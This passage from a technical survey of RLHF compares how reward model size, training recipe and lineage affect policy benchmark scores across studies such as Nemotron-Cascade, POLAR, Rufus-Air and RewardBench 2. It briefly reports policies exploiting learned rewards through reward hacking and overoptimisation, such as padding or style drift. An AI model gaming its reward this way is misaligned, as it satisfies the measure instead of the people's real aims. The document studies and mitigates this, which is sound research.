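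The researchers doubt that RewardBench could have predicted these results. In their experience, a low score was a good warning of a poor policy, but they learned little from an extra point or two above 90. The reward model's susceptibility to tricks such as padding mattered more.

### Keeping a weak reward model usable

With the 7B reward model, training tended to collapse early. Wang and colleagues found three measures that delayed the collapse.

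The first measure was a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. The second was to average the training loss within each answer first, which limited the growth in answer length. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives a 10,000-token answer ten times the weight of a 1,000-token one, whereas averaging within each answer first gives them equal weight. The last measure was reward shaping, which standardises each reward within its group, as GRPO does, then applies tanh to limit the result to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation above average gets 0.76 and an answer two above gets 0.96, so an extreme score that the reward model gives in error can't dominate the update.

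The table gives the best checkpoint of each run before it collapsed. All three runs used the KL penalty.

| Set-up with the 7B reward model | Best step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style control | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 64.6 | 52.6 |
| Averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
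| Same, with reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 48.0 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

Wang and colleagues present this as a success. Training did last longer, but the benefits are less clear. Changing the averaging raised scores on both versions of Arena-Hard and, slightly, on AIME. Reward shaping allowed 400 more steps, and together they raised the plain Arena-Hard score by another 2.1 points but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8 and the AIME 2025 score by 2.0. Much of the extra training seems to have changed the policy's style, as one would expect from overoptimisation, which stable training can either prevent or prolong.

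The three measures were unnecessary with the 72B reward model. The researchers used it to train their own 8-billion-parameter policy, once with all three measures and once with none. The policy trained without them scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard and 75.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 90.0 and 73.8 for the policy trained with them. The two LiveCodeBench results differed by 0.2 points or less.

A fixed recipe therefore favors some reward models over others. The comparison of four sizes used the plain recipe, with no KL penalty or shaping, which suits a 72B reward model. A recipe adapted to the 7B model might have narrowed the gap. Ivison and colleagues instead adjusted the KL penalty to the size of the reward model. Their method shows what each reward model can do with some tuning, while the Nemotron comparison shows what happens when a developer swaps one for another without changing the recipe.

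### Five conventional reward models and four policies

In both of those studies, the researchers trained their own reward models. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, compared five published reward models and their own, POLAR. They trained four policies with PPO, evaluated them on 20 benchmarks and averaged the results over several random seeds. All four policies started as finished chat models, not SFT models that had yet to go through RLHF.

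| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 57.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 57.9 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM 72B | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
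| POLAR 7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

Among the five conventional reward models, WorldPM ranked first and Skywork-Reward 27B second for every policy. The gap between the best and the worst ranged from 1.9 to 3.9 points, wider than the 1.2 points that separated the Tülu 2 runs. These reward models differ in size, data and base model, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

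Two pairs in the table come closer to isolating the effect of size. The InternLM2 reward models were trained on the same preference data, more than 2.4 million examples. Going from 7 to 20 billion parameters raised the policies' average scores by a mean of 0.5 points, though one policy got slightly worse. The Skywork models were also trained on the same data, 80,000 pairs, but one is built on Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. Going from 8 to 27 billion parameters also raised scores by 0.5 points.

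In a third, even cleaner comparison, the researchers tried to find out where POLAR's advantage came from. They trained two conventional reward models from the same model family, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the same human rankings. The larger one predicted human preferences with 70.8% accuracy, against 63.3% for the smaller. It raised the InternLM3 policy's average from 57.6 to 59.7. Instruction following improved by 4.7 points and open-ended chat by 3.4, but maths by only 0.6.

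On the automatically graded benchmarks, a better reward model mostly meant less damage from training, a pattern visible in the category scores but not in the averages. Training against InternLM2-Reward 7B lowered the maths scores of all four policies by 2.2 to 3.2 points, while with WorldPM the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 2.0. The difference was larger in coding for the Llama policy, which started at 70.7 and finished at 59.2 with InternLM2-Reward 7B and 70.9 with WorldPM. A developer who looked only at the final scores might credit WorldPM with an 11.7-point gain in coding, when the policy had improved by only 0.2 points from where it started.

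On the judge-scored chat benchmarks, however, the Llama policy scored lowest when trained with WorldPM, at 21.4. With the other four reward models, it scored between 24.6 and 26.5. All five results were well above the starting score of 15.6.

POLAR's lead is larger than any difference among the conventional models, but swapping in POLAR also changes the reward model's inputs and training method. Besides the prompt and the policy's answer, POLAR takes in a reference answer written by a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, and it scores the policy's answer by its consistency with the reference. Before learning from human rankings, it trains on trillions of tokens of model-written text to tell whether two passages came from the same model.

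Experiments on the InternLM3 policy tested the effects of reference answers and extra pretraining separately. At 7 billion parameters, adding reference answers to a conventional reward model raised the policy's average score from 59.7 to 60.8. The extra pretraining raised it further, to 63.2, although the reward model's accuracy on human preferences barely changed (76.3% with the pretraining and 76.5% without). Supervised training on the reference answers gave 56.4, no better than the starting policy. The references evidently hold useful information, but the policy benefited from it only through reinforcement learning.

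### A reported gain of 12 points

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their method makes a reward model build its score from a few non-negative features so that it relies less on irrelevant cues such as length. It raised the RewardBench score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 93.1 to 93.6. They then used PPO to train two Llama policies on 20,000 prompts and tested them on eight benchmarks, reporting average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting policies.

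Those figures don't match the individual scores. The first starting policy's eight scores average 67.5, not the printed 62.83, and the second's average 62.1, not 55.68. The gains are therefore about 7.5 and 0.2 points.

Most of the average gain of 7.5 points comes from two benchmarks. The policy's score rose from 32.6 to 72.0 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and from 66.5 to 83.3 on RACE, a reading comprehension test. The other six gained 0.6 points on average. The starting policy probably knew many of the trivia answers already, and RLHF probably led it to answer in a form that the grading program could read. Training on 20,000 general prompts can't have taught it the answers to thousands of trivia questions.

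The second policy gained 7.5 points on IFEval but lost 11.8 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 5.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. It averaged 62.8 with the baseline labelled SK, apparently the original Skywork model, and 62.3 with the new method. The study gives good evidence that changing the reward model can greatly alter individual scores, but hardly any that it reliably improves a policy's abilities.

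### Why the results differ

Six of the comparisons change the size of the reward model and keep the preference data the same. The InternLM2 and Skywork rows in the table are averages over four policies.

| Study | Reward models | Change in overall average | Change in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2 | 13B to 70B | +0.6 | +5.0 (GSM8K) |
| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 3 | 8B to 70B | +0.9 | +3.8 (all reasoning) |
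| Dou and colleagues, InternLM2 | 7B to 20B | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Dou and colleagues, Skywork | 8B to 27B | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dou and colleagues, own models | 1.8B to 7B | +2.1 | +0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B to 72B | not reported | about +3 (AIME 2025) |

The averages are similar even though the studies have little in common. The only gain above one point came from the pair with the smallest and least accurate starting reward model, which had the most room to improve.

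Maths results vary more, partly because some models had more room to improve than others. Qwen2.5 7B began at 91% on GSM8K, and its score stayed between 88.7% and 91.4% with all five conventional reward models. Tülu 2 began at 46% on the same test, and AceReason scored just over 50% on the harder AIME 2025. Those two cases produced the two largest gains on a single maths test, which makes sense given how much room there was for improvement.

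The starting policy also affects whether a weak reward model looks harmless. Tülu 2 had no prior preference training, and even the worst of its four reward models added 4.8 points to its average. The finished chat models in the study by Dou and colleagues had less room to improve and more room to get worse, and neither Qwen policy improved on average with InternLM2-Reward 7B. Researchers could therefore conclude from a fresh SFT model that almost any reward model will do, or from a finished model that RLHF isn't worth running without a good one.

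Differences in reward model accuracy explain little of the variation in benchmark performance after RLHF. The Tülu 2 reward models differed by up to 19 points on RewardBench, but the average benchmark scores after training hardly changed. The Nemotron reward models differed by up to three points, and AIME 2025 scores varied by about the same amount. Malik and colleagues also saw PPO results level off among reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2.

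The amount of training may matter more. Each Tülu 2 policy generated about 61,000 answers under a KL penalty. The Nemotron recipe calls for hundreds of thousands, with no penalty, and Dou and colleagues drew on a pool of 1.25 million prompts. Short training with a KL penalty leaves less room for overoptimisation, so it could make good and mediocre reward models look alike. No study has tested this directly by repeating one comparison at several training lengths.

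A reward model may also suit some policies better than others. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Dou and colleagues' coding scores are consistent with this. InternLM2-Reward 7B raised the InternLM3 policy's coding score by 4.2 points, but lowered the scores of the two Qwen policies by 3.4 and 6.4 points and Llama's by 11.5. Still, the same two reward models had the highest average scores for all four policies, so in that study a poor match affected particular benchmarks more than the overall ranking of reward models.

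## Which benchmarks respond to RLHF, and which do not?

Replacing one reward model with another usually changes a policy's average score by about a point. Adding an RLHF stage to a pipeline that had none can raise a chat score by 20 points and lower an instruction-following score by as much, while MMLU barely changes. When developers report the effect of RLHF on a model, they nearly always mean the effect of adding the whole stage, and readers can infer little from it about how much a better reward model would have helped.

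Few developers publish scores from immediately before and after RLHF. Two of the most useful sets come from Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, which begins its reinforcement learning with RLHF, and Amazon's Rufus-Air, which ends with it.

### RLHF as the first stage

Wang and colleagues tested their Nemotron-Cascade models after every stage of training. The table gives scores for an 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before it answers, and the score changes for a 14-billion-parameter model of the same kind. The RLHF prompts left out maths and competitive programming.

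| Benchmark | Subject | 8B before | 8B after | 8B change | 14B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Open-ended chat | 71.7 | 89.9 | +18.2 | +16.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Contest programming | 56.7 | 67.3 | +10.6 | +9.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 71.6 | 75.1 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 83.8 | 86.4 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 30.2 | 33.3 | +3.1 | +4.3 |
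| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science | 64.2 | 67.3 | +3.1 | +3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge with more reasoning | 74.5 | 76.2 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| IFBench | Unfamiliar exact instructions | 23.2 | 23.9 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 83.6 | 83.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 66.3 | 45.5 | −20.8 | −13.6 |

(The changes here come from subtracting the scores, because three of the changes printed for the 14B model don't match them.)

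A third model, which can answer with or without reasoning, changed in much the same way. It gained 20.1 points on Arena-Hard and 10.5 on LiveCodeBench v6, and lost 20.7 on IFEval. The pattern is therefore not specific to one run, but all three models used the same reward model and training recipe.

Scores changed more on knowledge tests that required more reasoning. MMLU, which tests recall, changed by at most 0.3 points for each of the three models, while GPQA Diamond rose by about three points. RLHF probably improved the policies' use of existing knowledge on questions that take several steps.

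### The coding gain

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in maths and code to the drop in verbosity and repetition described earlier. On LiveCodeBench, the model that has both modes reasoned much more briefly after RLHF and solved more problems at every level of difficulty. The next stage, which trained it to follow exact instructions, shortened the reasoning by another 20%, but accuracy fell by half a point. Later training on maths and code made the reasoning longer again, and accuracy rose. Shortening the reasoning seems to have helped only when it removed padding.

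RLHF added 10.6 points to the 8B reasoning model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, while a later programming stage, which rewarded the model only if its code passed every test, added 2.9. RLHF had the advantage of going first, when points were easier to gain. But going first helped it less in maths, where the dedicated maths stage added 7.9 points on AIME 2025, more than twice what RLHF had added.

It isn't clear why code gained three times as much as maths. Room for improvement can't fully explain the difference, because RLHF recovered about a quarter of the points the 8B model had been missing on LiveCodeBench v6 but only an eighth on AIME 2025. The SFT model may have repeated itself or left answers unfinished more often on programming problems. A run that penalised both, without a preference score, would show how much of the gain needs a reward model.

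### The loss on IFEval

The 8B model lost more on IFEval than it gained on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues attribute the IFEval drop mainly to RLHF prompts that resembled IFEval's, so the policy learned its new habits on the kind of request the test uses. They also blame the conflict between the answers people like and strict limits on length or wording. The model's score on IFBench, which covers types of instruction that IFEval lacks, rose slightly. That fits their explanation, but the score started at only 23.2, so it had less room to fall.

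The next stage repaired the damage. A checker alone would have created a new problem, because it ignores the quality of the writing. In early experiments, this kind of reward had made the policies worse at chat. For the reasoning models, the researchers therefore combined the checker with the reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-z}} & \text{if the answer passes the checker} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

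Here $z$ is the reward model's score, standardised within the group of answers to the same prompt. A passing answer of average quality gets a reward of 1.5, and one a standard deviation better gets 1.73. A failing answer gets zero, regardless of quality. With this reward, the 8B model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, but its Arena-Hard score fell by 3.6 points.

*Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025), from an earlier Nvidia project, reports the same conflict between Arena-Hard and IFEval. RLHF raised a 49-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. It also improved every other benchmark tested except IFEval, although neither the prompts nor the reward model had been designed for maths, coding or science. Bercovich and colleagues speculate that RLHF helped the model use knowledge and skills it already had. They also found that training for IFEval could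 lower Arena-Hard scores. They eventually merged several versions of the model and chose a blend that balanced the two benchmarks.

A better reward model might avoid the trade-off. Wang and colleagues suggested using a large generative reward model that could also judge whether an answer follows strict instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a pipeline with such a model, based on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and reports that RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following.

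However, the reward model may not account for all of the improvement. RLHF lasted about 30 steps in the new pipeline, compared with 800 in the old one, and included a KL penalty that the old one lacked. The developers also trained only in reasoning mode. When they included answers without reasoning, instruction following got so much worse that the policy permanently lost gains from earlier training, even with the generative reward model.

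### RLHF as the last stage

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from a public base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active per token. Before RLHF, they trained it on example answers, then with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, and finally as an agent that uses tools, writes software and searches the web. For RLHF, they used a public Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters and penalized long answers. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

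| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | +14.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | +6.0 |
| IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.75 | −1.25 |

Only the judge-scored results moved appreciably. The drop on AIME 2024 amounts to less than half a problem out of 30.

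Creative writing also gained more than hard prompts in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. In a comparison run of 160 RLHF steps, the creative writing score rose from 40.6 to 71.2 and the hard-prompt score from 71.5 to 80.7. Reward models learn taste from preferences, and taste matters more in a short story than in a hard prompt, which often contains a technical problem that the policy has to solve. The hard-prompt score was a point higher at step 100 than at the end of the run, so of the two, only creative writing improved in the last 60 steps.

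RLHF probably improved maths less in Rufus-Air because the policy already reasoned well before RLHF began. Chang and colleagues also noticed padding, but in the final answers, which had grown longer during earlier training without becoming more useful. Shortening a final answer makes it more pleasant to read but doesn't help the policy finish an AIME problem. RLHF was also brief, so it had less time to help or harm performance. Its effect on contest programming is unknown because there is no LiveCodeBench score from just before RLHF.

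### First or last?

Where RLHF comes in a pipeline affects how much credit it gets for benchmark gains. Wang and colleagues at first ran it after the maths and code stages. They moved it to the front because the maths stage then started from a stronger policy and needed fewer steps.

If the maths stage had come before RLHF, it could have done much of the shortening. At the start of that stage, 30–50% of answers typically exceeded a 24,000-token limit. After about 100 steps, the share had fallen to around 15%. RLHF can therefore add 10.6 points in coding when the SFT model is wordy, but it should add less when the policy has already learned to be concise.

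When RLHF comes first, later training stages reverse some of the improvement in chat. The 8B model's Arena-Hard score fell from 89.9 after RLHF to 85.4 after the coding stage.

Chang and colleagues left RLHF until last for a different reason. A learned reward is easier to exploit than unit tests, so they wanted to train the policy against it as briefly as possible. But a final stage can damage what the model learned in earlier stages, and no later stage will repair the loss, so they monitored AIME and IFBench as well as chat.

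Developers have not settled on when to do RLHF relative to other training stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) places it after training on automatically checked tasks and software engineering. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* places it after instruction following but before code. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes a model that went through RLHF before its training on agent tasks.

### Prompts to keep away from the reward model

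The Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air teams both found that some prompts do more harm than good in RLHF. For Wang and colleagues, these included the maths prompts that had lowered AIME 2025 scores by about two points. They also took their RLHF prompts only from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

To compare prompts from three public preference datasets, Chang and colleagues first scored the answers already in each one. HelpSteer3 looked the easiest to judge, with an average score gap of 6.7 between chosen and rejected answers, compared with 5.0 for Arena Human Preference and 4.2 for HH-RLHF. But when the policy was trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model could separate the dataset's existing answers but struggled to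 score the policy's own answers consistently.

Training on every prompt in HH-RLHF, a 2022 collection of short conversations about being helpful and harmless, also made the policy noticeably worse, especially at coding and instruction following. The researchers then removed every example with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answer and trained the released model on the remaining 75,815 prompts, about two thirds of the original number. They also rejected instruction-following and agent prompts because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met complicated requirements. They give no scores for the failed trials, so it is hard to say how much the wrong prompts hurt performance.

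The choice of training prompts depends partly on the reward model. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, maths prompts worked well with the 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with one of the smaller ones. A stronger reward model may therefore improve scores on a maths benchmark by making more maths prompts usable in training, even if it adds little on ordinary conversation.

### The alignment tax

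Early RLHF often lowered models' scores on standard benchmarks. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that it reduced InstructGPT's performance on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. They called this loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF updates removed much of the loss, and worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

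Later results don't support a general tax. RLHF improved nearly everything in Nemotron-Cascade, and the heavy loss was confined to IFEval. Still, some developers continue to give up a little maths and code for a more versatile model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, give results for a 32-billion-parameter model before and after its last stage of general reinforcement learning. That stage used automatic checks as well as reward models, so its effects can't all be put down to preferences. In reasoning mode, the changes were:

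| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 89.4 | 93.8 | +4.4 |
| IFEval | 78.4 | 85.0 | +6.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 91.0 | 90.9 | −0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.0 | 68.4 | −0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −1.5 |

The preceding stage, which taught the model to answer without reasoning when asked, had already lowered its scores with reasoning by 1.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and chose to accept the loss. The losses occurred in the reasoning mode, which earlier training had already optimised for hard problems, while without reasoning the same model gained 2.5 points on AIME 2024 and 4.2 on GPQA Diamond in the last stage.

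DeepSeek's R1 showed no such drop in maths or code. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a final stage of 1,700 steps that rewarded correct answers on reasoning tasks throughout. They added preference rewards and general prompts only for the last 400 steps, because they had found that longer training against a reward model may lead to reward hacking. Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and IFEval from 78.1 to 83.3, while AIME 2024 gained 1.7 points and LiveCodeBench 1.3. The policy was also training on maths and code, so the small gains there may have had nothing to do with the reward models.

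### Truthfulness, safety and agent tasks

Evidence about truthfulness is sparse and mixed. R1's score on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, rose from 24.9 to 30.1 in the final stage, but its score on a Chinese version fell from 66.9 to 63.7. RLHF can cause such changes without affecting what the model knows. Both scores count correct answers, so a model can gain points by guessing more often or lose them by declining more questions.

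Yang and colleagues used an in-house test of whether the model spots false premises in questions instead of inventing an answer. The score rose by 6.8 points with reasoning and by 2.1 without it. Outsiders can't inspect the test, and because the rewards were mixed, we can't tell how much the preference model contributed.

For the recent pipelines, there are hardly any safety scores from both before and after RLHF. Guo and colleagues trained R1 against a dedicated safety reward model but tested safety only on the finished model, which they rated moderately safe, on a par with GPT-4o. Harmlessness was also one aim of RLHF in Rufus-Air, but Chang and colleagues report only chat, maths and instruction-following results for that stage. Older experiments don't provide a useful comparison either, because Tülu 2 already scored above 90 on its safety tests before RLHF.

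Agent tasks have better coverage. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix 500 real faults in software projects, rose by two to four points in all three Nemotron-Cascade models. R1 gained 3.6 points on it and 8.5 on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, again from a mixture of rewards. Qwen3's score rose by 15.1 points on an in-house test of tool use, but by only 1.9 on BFCL v3, a public test of the same skill. Part of the larger gain probably reflects formats that the model was trained on directly during that stage.

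Rufus-Air's scores on search benchmarks were mostly flat after RLHF. BrowseComp, which requires persistent web research, went from 37.2 to 37.1, and a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam stayed at 51.1. Seal-0, where search engines return conflicting information, fell from 54.0 to 51.4, a difference of three questions out of 111. Chang and colleagues don't attribute this drop to RLHF.

A benchmark's scoring rule can also hide progress on long tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* gives an example from agent training rather than RLHF. To pass a task on the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, an answer must score at least 0.75 for coverage of the required claims. Further training kept raising coverage but not the pass rate. Similarly, a reward model that makes answers somewhat more complete could leave the official score unchanged.

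### Effects by type of benchmark

The table separates the effect of adding a training stage from the effect of changing the reward model within that stage. The ranges cover the pipelines in this section and the controlled comparisons in the previous one. Developers observed these results under very different conditions, so the ranges are not forecasts.

| Benchmark family | Adding a stage with a reward model | Changing the reward model | Likely cause |
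|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recall within 1 point; up to +3 where questions need reasoning | About 1 point | Better use of existing knowledge; few or no new facts |
| Maths | −1 to +4 | −1 to +5 | Finished reasoning; more step-by-step work |
| Code | +9 to +11 before other reinforcement learning (thin: one pipeline); −2 to +1 in late, mixed stages | Usually about 1 point, but 12 for one policy | Less repetition; damage from a poor reward model |
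| Exact instruction following | −21 to −14 in one pipeline; near 0 in short runs; +5 to +7 with mixed rewards | About +5 (thin: one comparison) | Conflict between pleasing answers and strict limits |
| Truthfulness | −3 to +7 (thin: mixed rewards only) | About +3 (thin: one comparison) | Willingness to guess or to question a premise |
| Safety | No recent before-and-after scores | Too little evidence | Refusals and tone |
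| Agent tasks | +2 to +4 in software repair; −3 to 0 in search (thin) | Too little evidence | Shorter reasoning; correct formats |
| Judged chat | +4 to +31 | −5 to +6 | Style and helpfulness, which the reward model scores directly |

Adding RLHF raised Nemotron-Cascade's LiveCodeBench results by about ten points, but moving from a 7-billion- to a 72-billion-parameter reward model changed code results by no more than one point. If the large gain came from cutting repetition, the small effect of reward model size makes sense, because even a mediocre reward model can give a low score to an answer that never ends. In maths, by contrast, the larger reward model raised AIME 2025 results by about three points, roughly as much as the whole RLHF stage added for the 8B model.

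That contrast is weak evidence at best, because the measurements come from different policies. Wang and colleagues compared the reward models on AceReason, which may have had little repetition left to cut after its earlier training. Running the same comparison on their wordier SFT model would show whether a small reward model can produce the full ten-point gain.

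## Does a high score on a reward model benchmark predict a better trained model?

A reward model's score on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well it will choose among finished answers, as in best-of-N sampling. When developers need a reward model to train a policy, the score mainly helps them rule out bad candidates, and the top scorer can produce a worse policy than a mid-ranked reward model.

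### Choosing among finished answers

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. In the best-of-16 test, each of their 113 reward models selected one of 16 answers per prompt from the open model Tülu 3 8B SFT. The prompts came from seven downstream benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2, HumanEval+ (a code test) and PopQA (a test of factual recall). The researchers graded each selected answer as if it were Tülu's only answer.

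Across the 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result. (A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a falling line.) The benchmark score therefore accounted for about three quarters of the variation in best-of-16 results. One would expect a close link, since picking the one correct answer out of four is much the same task as picking the best of 16.

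Of the skills RewardBench 2 tests, factuality tracked the downstream average best, perhaps because spotting false statements helps in many subjects. The mathematics score predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well, so a developer who mainly wants better code may learn more from it than from the overall score. Focus and ties correlated more weakly with downstream results because none of the seven downstream benchmarks directly tests those skills.

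IFEval and PopQA results tracked both RewardBench 2 and the other downstream benchmarks less closely. Malik and colleagues suggest that these two test skills that have less in common with the others. That seems plausible. Even the reward model with the best overall score got only 66.3% of RewardBench 2's precise-instruction items right. PopQA tests factual recall, often of obscure facts, and if the policy hasn't learned a fact, there may be no correct answer among the 16 responses the reward model chooses from.

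The correlation of 0.87 is also partly due to favourable conditions. The researchers used the weaker SFT model to generate answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The reward models also ranged from excellent to deliberately degraded, and a wide range makes a correlation look stronger. Among 14 of the better ones, which the researchers also used to train policies, the correlation falls to 0.65.

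### Training a policy

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same SFT model against 17 reward models of their own. The PPO prompts came from the Tülu 3 preference data, and each policy's score is an average over nine downstream benchmarks. The SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO, and Tülu 3 8B DPO, which was trained with DPO on the same preference data, scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
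|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, with Tülu data in training | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tülu model, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

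The nine well-matched reward models in the first row produced policies with nearly equal scores, although their own benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 68.5, produced a policy that scored 59.8. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is slightly negative, at −0.26, but the policies are so close together that the sign means little.

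Low RewardBench 2 scores did identify the reward models that would be useless or harmful. The researchers deliberately made three bad ones by flipping preferences in the training data. The worst scored 6.1, far below the 25% that guessing would get on most items, because it had learned to prefer bad answers. Training against it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Another scored 22.1, close to chance, and left the policy almost unchanged at 54.2. The third scored 41.4 and raised the policy to 56.4. Higher scores therefore went with better policies up to about 50, but among the well-matched reward models, further increases brought no visible benefit.

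The plateau may be flatter here than in ordinary practice. Malik and colleagues tried various training settings and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, so a reward model that soon led to overoptimisation could still appear to produce a good policy. The DPO result also suggests that a score of about 60 may be close to the highest this policy could reach with this preference data, however accurate the reward model.

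### A reward model from a different lineage

The other five reward models all scored at least 65.8 on RewardBench 2, yet each trained a worse policy than the reward model that scored 49.8. Three of the five started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model, instead of a Tülu model. Llama Instruct and the Tülu models descend from the same pretrained Llama model and split text into tokens in the same way, and they differ only in their later fine-tuning. The mismatch still removed about three quarters of the gain. The policies averaged 55.6, compared with 60.1 for the well-matched group.

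In one nearly controlled comparison, two reward models were trained on the same preference data, at the same learning rate, for one pass. The one built on the Tülu SFT model scored 68.0 on RewardBench 2 and trained a policy that reached 60.4. The one built on Llama Instruct scored 72.6, but its policy reached only 54.5. Another Llama-based reward model with the same recipe did slightly better, at 55.8. The Llama-based reward models had the best best-of-16 results of all 17 reward models, so they could pick good answers from a fixed set, but they worked poorly for training this particular policy.

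Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Reward models built on the final Tülu 3 model, which had completed reinforcement learning, worked about as well as those built on the SFT model, so the reward model does not have to start from exactly the same weights as the policy.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model or its relatives. When reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, those from each model family ranked their relatives' answers higher than reward models from other families did. This preference may contribute to the mismatch, but the researchers did not test whether it causes the loss after PPO.

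### A reward model trained on different prompts

The remaining two reward models had the right lineage but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. Adding the Tülu preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes as in the 58.5 run, raised the score to 60.4.

Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar prompts, but the answers in the training data differ too. The Tülu data includes answers generated by the SFT model itself, so a reward model trained on it has also been trained on the kind of answer that the policy generates.

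The Skywork-only reward models were also weak at best-of-16, which doesn't use PPO prompts. They scored 49.2 and 50.0, below five of the six normal reward models trained on Tülu data alone, all of which had lower RewardBench 2 scores. This is probably partly because RewardBench 2 counts focus and factuality equally in its final score, although factuality is the best predictor of these downstream results and focus is a poor one. One of the Skywork-only reward models scored 93.7 on focus and 62.9 on factuality, while a counterpart trained on Tülu data scored 71.3 and 74.3.

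### Copying the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Because of these mismatches, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model, meaning its preference data and training settings, within their own pipeline rather than simply download the model. That means starting from a model in the policy's own line and including preference data on prompts like those planned for reinforcement learning. In the comparison above, a developer who downloaded the Llama-based checkpoint for its higher score would have ended up 5.9 points below one who applied the same recipe to the Tülu model.

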